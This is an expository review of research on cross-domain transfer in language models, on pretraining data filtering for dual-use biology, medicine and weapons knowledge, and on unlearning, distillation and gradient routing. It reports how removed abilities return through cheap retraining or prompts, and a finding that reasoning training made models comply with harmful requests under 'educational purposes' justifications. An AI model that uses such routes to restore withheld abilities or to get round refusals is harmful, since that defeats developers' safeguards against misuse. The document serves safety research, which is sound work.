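Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic*. They built 2,000 problems covering every combination of two topics, probability and combinatorics (the mathematics of counting), and two methods. One method is to find an invariant, something that no allowed move can change, such as the color of the square a chess bishop stands on. The other, double counting, is to count the same collection in two ways and set the results equal.

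This gives four sets of 500 problems. Suppose the target set is probability problems solved with an invariant. One copy of a model trains on combinatorics problems also solved with an invariant, and another trains on probability problems solved with the other method. Neither copy sees the target set before the test. Each set is used once as the target, once as the same-method training set, and once as the same-topic training set, so a set that happened to be unusually good for training would help the same-method and same-topic results equally.

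Training on the same method gave higher accuracy than training on the same topic, by an average of 10.8 percentage points across five models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. A second design, with 800 problems, combined number theory and geometry with two other methods: counting the unwanted cases and subtracting them, and the pigeonhole principle (if eleven letters go into ten boxes, at least one box must hold two or more). Training on the same method led by 14.3 points in that design. It gave the better result in all 40 comparisons of one model on one target. Meta's Llama 3 8B solved 0.8% of the combinatorics problems with invariants before training, 6.4% after training on the same topic and 25.7% after training on the same method. For Qwen3-4B, training on the same topic lowered accuracy by an average of 6.3 points in the first design.

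Similar wording in the problems can't explain this, because same-topic problems resembled the targets more closely. But the models were learning to write solutions, and two solutions by the same method presumably have similar wording, which might explain some of the result. The problems were also synthetic, and Goudarzi and colleagues kept only those that a model naturally solved by the intended method, whereas real problems can often be solved by several methods.

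Still, the result is a problem for anyone who wants to divide abilities by subject, because a developer who leaves a subject out of training may still teach its methods through other subjects. It would be easier to keep a model weak in a subject that consists mostly of facts than in one that consists mostly of general methods applied to a few facts. However, all four topics were mathematics, so the experiment doesn't show whether a method learned there would help in biology or law.

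### Training by reward in several domains

*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on 3,000 problems from one domain at a time. The problems came from Guru, a collection the team built of 92,000 problems with checkable answers in six domains. The models got better at mathematics, code and science whichever domain they trained on. They got better at logic puzzles, questions about tables and predicting a program's output mainly when they trained on that same kind of problem. Within mathematics and code, training on other domains raised scores much more on the easier tests than on the harder ones.

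In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found much the same with a smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Base. The table gives the change in accuracy during training, in percentage points.

| Trained on | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
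| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

Training on logic problems about islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth improved mathematical ability almost as much as training on mathematics did, but training on mathematics did little to improve performance on the logic problems. *Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) also reports that transfer to other domains differs greatly depending on which single domain is used for training.

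The large gains in mathematics need careful interpretation, because the model's starting score depends on the test settings. The model began at around 40% on a standard set of 500 problems, but Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, tested the same untrained model on the same problems with different settings and got 71.6%. In science, the model began at about 10% on questions with four options, where guessing would score 25%, and mathematics training raised its score only to 19.6%. Some of this apparent transfer must be the model learning to give an answer in the required form.

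Better formatting explains only part of the improvement. Yin and colleagues found in their own runs that just 1.8% of the untrained model's answers had good reasoning in a bad format. Reasoning errors fell from 26.6% to about 20% after reward-based training, including when the model had trained on ordinary chat requests.

### Where transfer comes from

Four explanations have reasonable support, and they probably all operate at once.

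One reason training in one domain can raise ability in others is that subjects share procedures. Ren and colleagues trained models on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers by simple arithmetic to reach a target. The game teaches almost no mathematics beyond arithmetic, but solving it requires trying a step, checking it and backtracking. After training on 20,000 worked games, Qwen3-14B's score rose from 14.7% to 41.7% on a hard competition exam, from 37.5% to 43.8% in coding and from 44.1% to 53.0% in graduate science. InternLM2.5-20B, a larger model that was initially weaker at reasoning, gained less than one percentage point on the competition exam, so the procedures seem to help only if a model has knowledge to apply them to.

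A related explanation is that training teaches a model to use long reasoning. When Ren and colleagues removed the exploratory thinking from their mathematics examples and kept only the final solutions, the competition score was 17.0%, compared with 66.0% when the thinking was included. But learning to persist also made models trained on the long examples comply with harmful requests more often, after producing justifications such as "for educational purposes". Training in mathematics can therefore weaken refusals in an unrelated domain, which is another reason not to assume that a model lacks an ability because it refuses to use it.

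Training may also draw out abilities that a model already had from pretraining. Cheng and colleagues suggest this is why mathematics, code and science improve so readily, since pretraining data contains a lot of all three. They cite earlier findings that even random or wrong rewards can improve mathematics scores, though much more in Qwen models than in others. One way to test this is to measure pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 96% chance (1 − 0.95^64) of solving it at least once in 64 attempts. If training raises its success rate to 40%, it has become more reliable at something it could already do.

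On competition mathematics, the 7-billion-parameter Guru model did better than its untrained version when each had a few attempts, but the advantage disappeared by 64 attempts. On zebra puzzles, in which the solver works out from clues who lives in which house, the Guru models kept an advantage as attempts increased, so training apparently added something new. Guru-7B scored 39.4% on these puzzles, while three other models trained with rewards mostly on mathematics or science scored 1% or less. The test gives partial credit, so scores that low probably also reflect badly formatted answers.

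The last mechanism, interference, works against transfer. Yang and colleagues trained a model on mathematics and then science, and it scored 83% in mathematics and 41% in science. In the reverse order, it scored 78% in mathematics and 25% in science, because the later mathematics training undid much of the science training. Training on science also made performance in logic worse, but training on a mixture of the two improved both. Cheng and colleagues likewise found that training on a mixture of all six domains worked about as well in each domain as training on that domain alone. Developers therefore have little reason to leave out a domain for the sake of the others.

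Almost all of this evidence comes from models with 32 billion parameters or fewer. Most are Qwen models, which were pretrained on an unusually large amount of mathematics, and this may partly explain why training in other domains improved their mathematics so easily.

### What a model forgets

If training in one domain reliably erased ability in others, a developer might get an uneven profile without trying. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared dozens of training runs that taught a 3-billion-parameter model mathematics, chemistry or the use of software tools. Scores on older abilities hardly changed when the model was trained with reinforcement learning, but fell, often sharply, when it was trained on worked examples.

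The best predictor of forgetting was how far the model's outputs on the new task had moved from those of the original model. Shenfeld and colleagues measured this with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to the same outputs:

KL = sum over outputs of p × ln(p / q)

Here p is the original model's probability for an output and q is the new model's. If the original model splits its probability evenly between two answers and the new one splits it 60 to 40, the divergence is 0.02. If the new one splits it 90 to 10, the divergence is 0.51. The divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a toy experiment with images of digits, and 71% in language models.

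Reinforcement learning keeps the divergence small because the model learns from its own attempts, so it tends to settle on a solution close to its original behavior. A worked example can pull it toward someone else's method. When Shenfeld and colleagues chose examples for the toy task that were correct and as close as possible to the original model, fine-tuning on them caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) also found that reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than fine-tuning in Llama and Qwen models, and traced the difference to learning from the model's own outputs. Refreshing those outputs once per pass through the data was enough to reduce forgetting substantially. Learning from the model's own outputs may not be enough everywhere. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) reports that in models that control robots,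 avoiding forgetting also took a large pretrained model and a method that trains only a small set of added parameters.

Forgetting looks milder in models that developers have released. Harmon and colleagues compared almost 30 models with their earlier versions, question by question, because an average can hide a loss. A model that forgets one president and learns another keeps the same score. They counted the questions that a model answered correctly before training and incorrectly afterwards, then subtracted the number expected from lucky guesses. Forgetting was mostly low to moderate, highest in culture and general knowledge, and similar for worked examples and reinforcement learning. These results don't contradict the controlled experiments, because the released models differed in their data and in many other ways.

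Forgetting is a poor way to control which domains a model is strong or weak in, because it affects abilities indiscriminately. No one has decided, for example, that a safe model should lack cultural knowledge. Harmon and colleagues also caution that when a model starts getting a question wrong, it may still have the knowledge but be less able to retrieve it.

### Why checkable domains have advanced fastest

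A reward is useful for training only if it is right nearly every time and practical to give millions of times. Automatic checks meet both conditions in mathematics and coding, but answers in other domains are harder to check. Cheng and colleagues kept 3,600 of 232,000 science questions after removing duplicates, unsuitable questions, and questions that were too easy or too unreliable to grade. They kept 54,400 of about 162,000 mathematics questions. They filtered science more strictly because another language model had to judge the answers, and its judgments were noisier than automatic checks.

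The journalist Timothy B. Lee offers a broader explanation in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities* (2026). He borrows the idea of a "sim-to-real gap", the difference between a simulation and the world it represents. A robot can learn to walk in simulation because a floor doesn't react to it. Hammering is harder to learn this way because small errors in the simulated forces between hand and hammer can teach a grip that fails in reality. Programming languages have exact rules, and so does Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check, so practice in programming and mathematics is almost the same as the real work. Most professional work involves other people, whom nobody can simulate well, so Lee expects AI to transform it much more slowly.

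The experiments support part of this. Yin and colleagues trained copies of a 4-billion-parameter model on 5,000 prompts each, varying the prompts and the source of the reward. Some copies received rewards from a checker for right answers, and others from a reward model, which is a separate model trained on human preferences to score whole responses.

| | Mathematics (%) | Coding (%) | Open-ended conversation (%) |
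|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics prompts, answer checker | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| Chat prompts, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 |

Rewards for correct mathematics improved conversation, but only about half as much as training directly on conversation. A model trained with a checker on 46 times as many prompts, from many subjects, reached just 30.3%. More practice on checkable tasks evidently doesn't replace practice at the target task, as Lee's argument implies.

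But the bottom row counts against a strong version of the argument. Conversation has no exact rules, and nobody simulated a person's reaction to each response. Training with a learned imitation of human preferences still produced large gains, which carried over to mathematics and code. Developers can therefore train for some uncheckable skills without a faithful simulation. It is uncertain how many skills this applies to, because another language model judged the conversations one response at a time. A single response is much easier to score than a negotiation or a building project, whose success depends on what many people do over months.

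Lee also relies on AI's modest effect so far on lawyers, architects and salespeople. This is weak evidence about ability, because regulation, liability and habit can all slow the use of a capable system. His argument explains the order in which skills have improved better than it shows which ones will stay behind. A skill that lags because it lacks a simulation or learned grader may catch up once a developer decides that building one is worth the money.

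## Can a subject be kept out of a model by filtering its training data?

In most experiments on transfer, researchers add training in one subject and look for changes in the others. With data filtering, they instead remove the material on one subject from the training data, train a model on the rest, and test what it can do. If abilities depend mainly on a shared core of reasoning, the model should be only a little worse at the missing subject than a model trained on all the data. If they depend mainly on data about each subject, it should be much worse at the missing subject and about as good at everything else.

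### From labels to a trained model

Pretraining data can contain hundreds of millions of documents, too many for people to read, so researchers filter them with a classifier, a small model that scores how likely each document is to be about the subject. They train the classifier on labeled examples, choose a threshold, and remove every document that scores above it.

Two numbers describe how well this works. Precision is the share of flagged documents that really belong to the subject, and recall is the share of the subject's documents that the classifier flags. A lower threshold raises recall, because less slips through, but it usually lowers precision, because more harmless text goes too. Researchers often combine the two in an F1 score:

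F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) used an even simpler tool to remove dual-use biology. It flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a list of about 6,000 technical terms. On a test set of scientific papers and web pages, this caught 98% of the documents about dual-use biology (recall), but only 44% of the documents it flagged were about that subject (precision), which gives an F1 score of 0.61. The low precision is less surprising given that the list included terms as ordinary as "bioinformatics" and "inactivated vaccine".

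Researchers also have to replace the text they remove, because training on less text could weaken the model for reasons unrelated to the subject. O'Brien and colleagues repeated a little of the remaining text so that every model trained on 550 billion tokens. Finally, researchers train an unfiltered model of the same size and design on the same amount of text, and give both models the same tests. Because the two models differ only in their data, this comparison avoids the problem with correlations between finished models.

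Filtering itself is cheap. The most expensive version that O'Brien and colleagues tried added 0.83% to the compute used for training.

### How much of the subject goes missing?

*Deep Ignorance* was a joint project of EleutherAI (a nonprofit research group), the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. Its models had 6.9 billion parameters. The "strong filter" removed every document that the word list flagged, which was 8.4% of documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.4% in a shorter final stage that used more scientific text. The "weak filter" was the same in the main stage, but in the final stage it used a second classifier to check the flagged documents and kept those classified as harmless, so it removed only 5.0%.

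The team measured the result with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on background knowledge that is a fairly harmless proxy for knowledge of biological weapons. The questions can often be answered with shortcuts. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, and three other models all picked the right answer to the same 405 of the 1,273 questions without seeing the question. O'Brien and colleagues removed those 405. They also ran a version that didn't show the model the options. In that version, they measured the probability the model gave each answer separately and counted the most probable one as its choice.

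| | Biology, options shown (%) | Biology, options hidden (%) | General ability, average of four tests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0 | 36.3 | 56.1 |
| Strong filter | 35.4 | 24.4 | 55.5 |
| Weak filter | 34.0 | 26.8 | 57.9 |
| Guessing | 25 | 25 | |

The filtered models did about as well as guessing when the options were hidden. General ability hardly changed. Almost all of the weak filter's apparent improvement comes from one test, in which the model has to give the last word of a passage. Without that test, the unfiltered and weakly filtered models average 59.0% and 59.2%.

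A low score could also mean that the filter had removed practice at multiple-choice questions along with the biology. To check, O'Brien and colleagues used the word list to filter a set of multiple-choice questions, then trained the unfiltered and weakly filtered models on the resulting 99,000 or so documents. Both models' biology scores rose by about two points, so the gap between them stayed at roughly ten points. This makes it much more likely that the filtered model lacked the knowledge than that it had it and failed to show it.

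Anthropic ran a similar experiment on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and got a much smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, report that accuracy on harmful questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, which they describe as a reduction of 33%. The raw fall is 2.9 points, or 9% of the original score. The larger figure comes from subtracting what a model would get by guessing among four options:

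- before filtering: 33.7 − 25 = 8.7 points above chance
- after filtering: 30.8 − 25 = 5.8 points above chance
- share that remains: 5.8 / 8.7 = 0.67, so a third has gone

Subtracting chance is reasonable because a model that knows nothing still scores 25% by guessing. If a model knows a fraction k of the answers and guesses the rest, its accuracy is k + (1 − k)/4. A score of 33.7% then means it knows 11.6% of the answers, and a score of 30.8% means it knows 7.7%. By this estimate, the filter reduced the number of answers the model knew by about a third, from roughly twelve in every hundred to eight.

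Small errors in the scores also change the calculated reduction a lot. Chen and colleagues give a margin of 0.4 points on each score. If both scores were off by that much in opposite directions, the reduction could be as low as 25% or as high as 41%. The unfiltered model scored close to chance, so the filter had little knowledge to remove. Because the questions came from the WMDP collection, some of the remaining 5.8 points may come from shortcuts like those O'Brien and colleagues found in its biology section.

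By the same formula, the filters in *Deep Ignorance* removed 42% to 50% of the above-chance score with the answer options shown, and 84% to 100% with them hidden. The question format can therefore affect a filter's apparent success as much as the choice of filter does.

Chen and colleagues found no significant drop in performance on prose, code, mathematics, general knowledge or ordinary chemistry and biology at their chosen filtering threshold, although the mathematics results were noisy. When they filtered too aggressively, performance on science dropped first.

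### Removing words instead of documents

Both of those projects removed whole documents. This discards unrelated text when a long page has only one paragraph on the subject, and it leaves material on the subject in the data when a page falls just under the threshold. A model can learn from even a small amount of leftover material. In 2019, OpenAI trained GPT-2 on documents that were meant to be English, but a few contained stray French sentences, and the model picked up some basic French.

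Rathi and Radford therefore filtered individual tokens. They tried to remove medicine while keeping biology, a neighboring subject. They chose medicine because the models they could train were too small to have dangerous abilities worth measuring but could still learn some medicine. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages.

Only 23% of those pages contained no medical tokens. The document classifier flagged 18% of pages, but only about half of the tokens on the flagged pages were medical. A document filter would therefore remove roughly one non-medical token for every medical one, and leave the medical text on the other pages.

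Rathi and Radford tried two ways of filtering tokens, masking and removal. Suppose the classifier flags "gave him adrenaline" in the sentence "The hikers waited while a medic gave him adrenaline, then walked back to the car". With masking, the model reads the whole sentence but isn't trained to predict the flagged words. It still uses them as context for predicting "then walked back", so it may learn something about them. Removal also replaces each flagged token with a meaningless placeholder, so the model never sees the words, but the text it reads has gaps.

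Removal had a much larger effect. For the largest models, it produced a compute slowdown of more than 7,000 on medical text, compared with about 30 for document filtering. Developers usually increase the amount of training text in proportion to the number of parameters, so compute grows with the square of model size. A slowdown of 7,000 therefore corresponds to a model about 84 times smaller, since 84 is roughly the square root of 7,000. The 1.8-billion-parameter model predicted medical text about as well as an ordinary model with some 20 million parameters after removal, and about as well as one with 330 million after document filtering.

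The 7,000 figure is probably less exact than it looks. Going from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters multiplies compute by only about 900, so the matching ordinary model would be smaller than any in the main series. The estimate presumably depends on extrapolating the curve to smaller models.

As a second measure, Rathi and Radford trained their largest models to answer multiple-choice questions, then tested them on questions from Indian medical entrance exams and the US medical licensing exam. The filtered models scored close to chance on both. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology and had no visible effect on other sciences or the humanities. Rathi and Radford couldn't run this comparison on smaller models because even the unfiltered ones had too little medical knowledge for a difference to show.

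They also asked the models common health questions and had Claude Sonnet 4 grade the answers. After token filtering, the answers were 10 to 20 times less correct than the unfiltered model's, depending on which of the paper's figures one uses, and three to four times less relevant and coherent. One model attributed botulism to bullying, peer pressure and social media. Another, asked how to tell a cold from Covid, wrote that a cold is "characterized by a lack of heat", evidently because it had learned the word only as a temperature. The models wrote more or less grammatical English about things they had never learned, roughly as one would expect if they really lacked the ability.

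A developer might still want a model to decline questions on a subject it doesn't know, instead of inventing answers. Rathi and Radford found that token removal did not make this harder, although some earlier work on toxic language suggested that filtering would, since a model may need to know what it is supposed to avoid. After being trained to refuse health questions, the token-filtered model refused them twice as often as the unfiltered model did and still answered ordinary requests. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

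This may be because a model can easily distinguish familiar words from unfamiliar ones. But the filtered models were poor at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease, so a developer who had removed both subjects would struggle to train different behavior for each.

An independent rerun supports the ranking of the methods but found more damage to biology. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medicine out of the training data for models with 113 million to 1 billion parameters and measured how much loss rose on the correct answers to test questions. In their largest model, token filtering raised loss by 3.04 in medicine, 1.01 in biology and 0.12 in general subjects, compared with 1.27, 0.44 and 0.03 for document filtering. Token filtering did more than twice as much damage to medicine, but both methods harmed medicine about three times as much as biology. These results don't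 directly test Rathi and Radford's claim that token filtering harms biology less when both methods have done equal damage to medicine, but they do suggest that a thorough filter will cause real harm in a closely related subject.

### Why the gap grows with model size

Rathi and Radford found that both kinds of filtering had larger slowdowns in larger models. The reason is that an ordinary model's loss on medical text falls faster with compute than a filtered model's does. Suppose both follow power laws:

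ordinary model: L = a × C^(−α)

filtered model: L = b × C^(−β), with β smaller than α

Setting the two losses equal gives the compute that an ordinary model would need to match the filtered one. Dividing the filtered model's compute C by that amount gives

slowdown = (b / a)^(1/α) × C^(1 − β/α)

The first factor is constant, so the slowdown grows as a power of compute. If β were half of α, 100 times the compute would make the slowdown 10 times larger. If the two exponents were equal, the slowdown from filtering would be the same at every model size.

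As long as β is above zero, larger filtered models are still better at predicting medical text than smaller ones, even though they improve more slowly than unfiltered models of the same size and the slowdown grows with scale. This result should therefore give limited comfort to a developer worried about what a model can do in absolute terms, and not just how it compares with an unfiltered one.

Protein language models provide a cleaner test. They learn from sequences of amino acids instead of words, and researchers can identify viral proteins from a public database instead of relying on a classifier to judge text. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, trained such models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins. On a test of predicting the effects of mutations,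 increasing model size improved the filtered models only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones on viral proteins, but 99% as much on other proteins. Filtering therefore had a larger effect on larger models, though the filtered models still improved somewhat on viral proteins as they grew. The effect was uneven, with most of the loss coming from a single family of viruses.

Roland and colleagues found the same trend in language models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, according to Maiwald and colleagues. Glarou and Jaggi's results are more mixed. Document filtering raised loss on medical questions by 1.2 to 1.4 at every model size. The increase from token filtering grew from 2.4 to 3.0 as models got larger, but part of that growth may have come from a stricter filter at the largest size. Because ordinary loss falls as models grow, a constant difference in loss can still mean a growing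 slowdown.

All of these models are far smaller than current frontier models, and the trend could reverse if a capable enough model can learn a subject from the few passages the filter misses.

### When the labels are wrong

Labeling single tokens is harder than labeling documents, because nobody has large collections of text with every medical word marked. Rathi and Radford made their own with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features, each of which tends to respond to one kind of content. They found 600 features that responded to medical content. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them, or if it activated one and stood next to a token already marked as medical. The second rule catches whole phrases, such as "insert the catheter", in which only the last word is medical on its own.

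This process takes too much compute to run on a whole training set, so the researchers used it to label about 8 million tokens and trained a small classifier on those labels. The classifier reads the text on both sides of each token, since only context shows whether "virus" refers to an infection or a computer program. The classifier's F1 score was 0.89.

To test the effect of classifier errors, Rathi and Radford flipped some of the classifier's labels at random and trained models on the data filtered with those labels. Even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective, though further errors mattered less and less. Filtering is therefore generally sensitive to errors, but a mediocre classifier can still work if the developer sets a low threshold for removing text and accepts the loss of harmless text.

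Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 tokens are medical. One filter threshold removes 90 of them, along with 10 harmless tokens. A lower threshold removes 99, along with 210 harmless tokens. Lowering the threshold therefore cuts the remaining medical text tenfold, from 10 tokens to 1, but the harmless text only from 890 to 690. A large enough model can learn the other subjects from what is left. In the experiments, as models grew, stricter filters brought them closer to being bad at medicine and good at everything else, although these filters also made every model somewhat worse overall.

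Token classifiers trained on rougher labels, which covered whole sentences or documents, produced filters only slightly worse than the original. A larger token classifier could also improve on labels from a much weaker one, but a document classifier couldn't.

A classifier that scores well on labeled examples may still be a poor filter. Chen and colleagues tested six classifiers on documents written by language models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a written set of rules did best, with an F1 score of 0.96, but it was too expensive to run on everything. They instead used a small fine-tuned model, which scored 0.94, and in one version added the Claude classifier as a second step. Filtering with both steps slightly increased the trained model's accuracy on harmful questions, which it was meant to reduce. They suspect that real pretraining documents differ too much from the artificial ones used to compare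 the classifiers.

Filtering also works better when it starts early. Rathi and Radford found it about ten times less effective when they waited until 40% of the way through training to begin.

### Putting the subject back

If filtering leaves an ability absent rather than hidden, restoring it should take a lot of new training. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of scientific papers on the missing subject, taken from the same collection as the test questions. The filtered models improved but still did noticeably worse than the unfiltered model had before any retraining. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles didn't raise their biology scores, so they had no hidden knowledge that general training could bring out. A blog post about the project, EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, describes the result as tamper resistance rather than robustness,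 because enough good data would eventually overcome it.

Most people could easily afford the compute for this. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one such retraining run would cost about $50. Restoring their own largest protein model cost at most about $80. Good data may be a greater obstacle. According to O'Brien and colleagues, the WMDP datasets and tests, which cover a fairly harmless stand-in for the real subject, cost more than $200,000 to make.

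Glarou and Jaggi's results look much less encouraging. Their largest model trained on about 20 billion tokens. After document filtering, it needed only 100,000 tokens of medical articles to match the unfiltered model's loss on such articles, and after token filtering it needed 230,000, about a thousandth of one percent of its original training. When they also interrupted pretraining at intervals to make the model worse at predicting medical text, it needed 2.1 million.

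The choice of measure probably explains much of the contrast with *Deep Ignorance*. A model that trains on medical articles quickly learns how people write them, which lowers its loss before it has learned much medicine, but it needs to know the facts to answer questions. The unfiltered model in this comparison did not get this extra training. Loss on a subject's text is a convenient measure of a filter's immediate effect, but it may exaggerate how quickly the ability returns.

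The other way to restore the subject is to put it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 new biology questions based on summaries of scientific papers. Without the summaries, the filtered models did little better than guessing. When the prompt included the relevant summary, they did nearly as well as the unfiltered model.

The filtered models could still read a technical passage on the missing subject and use it to answer correctly. They lacked the facts but kept the general skills needed to use them. A search tool may therefore largely remove the weakness when the facts are easy to find, although a person with the same tool could also look them up directly. The questions were designed to be easy for anyone who had the summary, so the experiment doesn't show how well a filtered model would do on a long project that needs many such facts at once.

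### Topics, skills and tests

A filter of this kind finds a subject by its content, especially its vocabulary. Medicine and virology suit it unusually well because they have thousands of terms that rarely appear elsewhere. Rathi and Radford want to remove any text that improves medical ability, and they acknowledge that their classifier uses medical knowledge as a proxy for this. Text without medical knowledge may also improve medical ability, because methods can carry over from one topic to another, as Goudarzi and colleagues found in mathematics.

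The tests favor the filters in a similar way. Rathi and Radford based their definition of medicine mostly on the topics in the exams they used. It left out psychiatry, public health and childcare, so a model that fails the exams may still know something about all three. O'Brien and colleagues extracted their word list from the collection of papers behind the WMDP-Bio questions. In both cases the researchers knew what the test would cover when they chose what to remove, but a developer trying to prevent real misuse has no list of the questions people will ask.

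Filtering seems to work less well on behavior than on knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues point to earlier work in which models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to manipulate into giving harmful answers. They suggest that filtering works for precise facts that appear in a small share of documents, but fails for tendencies a model can pick up from almost any text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise concludes that filtering seems more effective for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviors.

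Some skills fall between these cases because the harmful and useful knowledge overlap. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question whether filtering can limit offensive hacking, which draws on much the same knowledge as defending a network. The biology results are somewhat encouraging, since models lost most of their medical knowledge and kept most of their biology. Hacking may be harder to separate from defense, though, because an attacker and a defender may study the same flaw in the same program.

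For dual-use subjects, Rathi and Radford suggest that a developer could offer the filtered model to the public and train a second copy on the missing material for trusted users. They expect this to be reasonably efficient for a developer who already has the data and compute, because most of the benefit of filtering comes early in training.

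## Can an ability be confined to a removable part of a network, or removed after training?

A developer who filters training data must decide what a model should not know before training begins, which is often too early. The developer may discover a dangerous ability only when testing the finished model, or may want to offer the ability to some users and withhold it from others. Training a new model on filtered data would solve either problem, but it would require another full training run. Researchers have tried two approaches that require less computation. One is unlearning, which means training a finished model to remove a chosen ability. The other is to train the model so that the ability develops in one part of the network, which the developer can delete later.

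### What unlearning changes

An unlearning method needs some examples from the forget domain and some from the retain domain. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, compare three common methods. The simplest, gradient difference, minimizes

− (loss on forget examples) + (loss on retain examples)

Ordinary training lowers the loss on all the training text. Here the minus sign makes training raise the loss on the forget domain, so the model gets worse at predicting that text while it trains normally on the rest. A second method, MaxEnt (short for maximizing entropy), trains the model to spread its probability evenly over all possible tokens when it is given forget text, which makes its predictions useless. Representation misdirection, or RMU, pushes the network's internal activity on forget text toward a random direction and keeps its activity on other text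 close to what it was.

These methods can badly damage a model's general ability. They also rest on the assumption that a model's answers to test questions are a good enough guide to the knowledge it retains. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for unlearning, states this assumption explicitly.

Unlearning usually leaves the targeted knowledge in the model. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) retrained unlearned models on some of the removed facts. The models regained 88% of their original accuracy on other removed facts that couldn't be guessed from the retrained ones, so those facts must still have been in the weights. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) reports that even fine-tuning on harmless, unrelated tasks can accidentally undo unlearning, and that the reasons for this fragility are still poorly understood.

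### Same answers, different weights

Lee and colleagues tested the best result that any unlearning method of this kind could aim for. They trained a 100-million-parameter model on English and Korean and a second model on English alone. Then they trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model's probabilities in both languages until the two were almost indistinguishable. Judging by its outputs, the bilingual model now knew no more Korean than the English-only model.

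It relearned Korean much faster than the English-only model learned it. Lee and colleagues also trained a new network with random starting weights on the same imitation task, and it learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. They got the same pattern when they removed multiplication and division from a model and kept addition and subtraction.

All three models gave nearly the same answers, so the difference had to lie in how their weights produced them. Very different weights can produce the same outputs, and fine-tuning presumably finds a solution close to where it starts. Disabling a skill requires a smaller change than dismantling everything in the network that supports it. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) adds that the durability of unlearning depends on which weights the method changes and can't be predicted from how far it moves them overall. This suggests that a skill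 depends on particular weights, but ordinary training doesn't reveal which ones, and other skills may need some of the same weights.

The Korean experiment also suggests a remedy, which is to train a new network to imitate the old one's outputs. This is called distillation, and the new network doesn't pick up abilities that the old one has but doesn't show. Lee and colleagues applied ordinary unlearning methods to a model and then distilled the result into a network with random weights. The new networks relearned the missing skill much more slowly than the unlearned models had, in some cases nearly as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. Distillation helped less when the unlearning had worked less well. In arithmetic, it helped less after the unlearning method RMU, which left 62% accuracy on the skills to keep and 6.8% on the skills to remove, than after MaxEnt, which left 80% and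 1.3%.

Distilling into a completely new network is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it by imitation:

damaged weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random noise

The number α controls how much of the old network is kept, and β sets the strength of the noise. A higher α made relearning slower but the repair longer. At the strongest setting, the repaired model resisted relearning as well as one retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data. The repair took 60 to 80% as much compute as that retraining, and only 0.01% of the pretraining data needed labels. But the repair adds to the compute already used to train the original model, so a developer who knew in advance what to remove would use less compute in total by filtering the data before training.

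The method has worked less well on a realistic model. When Lee and colleagues removed knowledge related to biological weapons and hacking from Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, the model relearned it more slowly. But its score on a broad test of general knowledge was 4.88% lower on average, and other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect that they stopped the repair too early, since it used text equal to only 0.015% of the original pretraining data. Developers with more compute may do better. Many already distill large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run, so unlearning beforehand would add little cost.

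### Choosing where a network learns

Finding a skill's weights after training is hard, so Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed choosing them in advance. After each prediction, training calculates a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change to each weight that would reduce the error. Gradient routing multiplies each change by a mask value, where one keeps the change and zero cancels it. For text from the domain to be removed, the mask is zero for most of the network and one for a chosen region. The whole network can still help to make the prediction, but only the chosen region is updated. After training, the developer deletes that region.

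Routing has an advantage over filtering on text that nobody has labeled, even though both methods have the same information about which text to treat differently. In one experiment, Cloud and colleagues routed the updates for a single token, "California", to one chosen dimension of a model's internal activity. Oregon, Texas and Sacramento became associated with the same dimension, although the researchers had not routed them. The researchers call this absorption. Once a region of the network has features that help to predict a subject, the model also uses them on unlabeled text about that subject. This reduces the error on that text, so the rest of the network has less to learn from it.

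Researchers trained a small model on children's stories and tried to remove its ability to model stories about trees and forests. Routing removed more of this ability than filtering did whenever some of those stories lacked labels. But it also made the model worse at the other stories.

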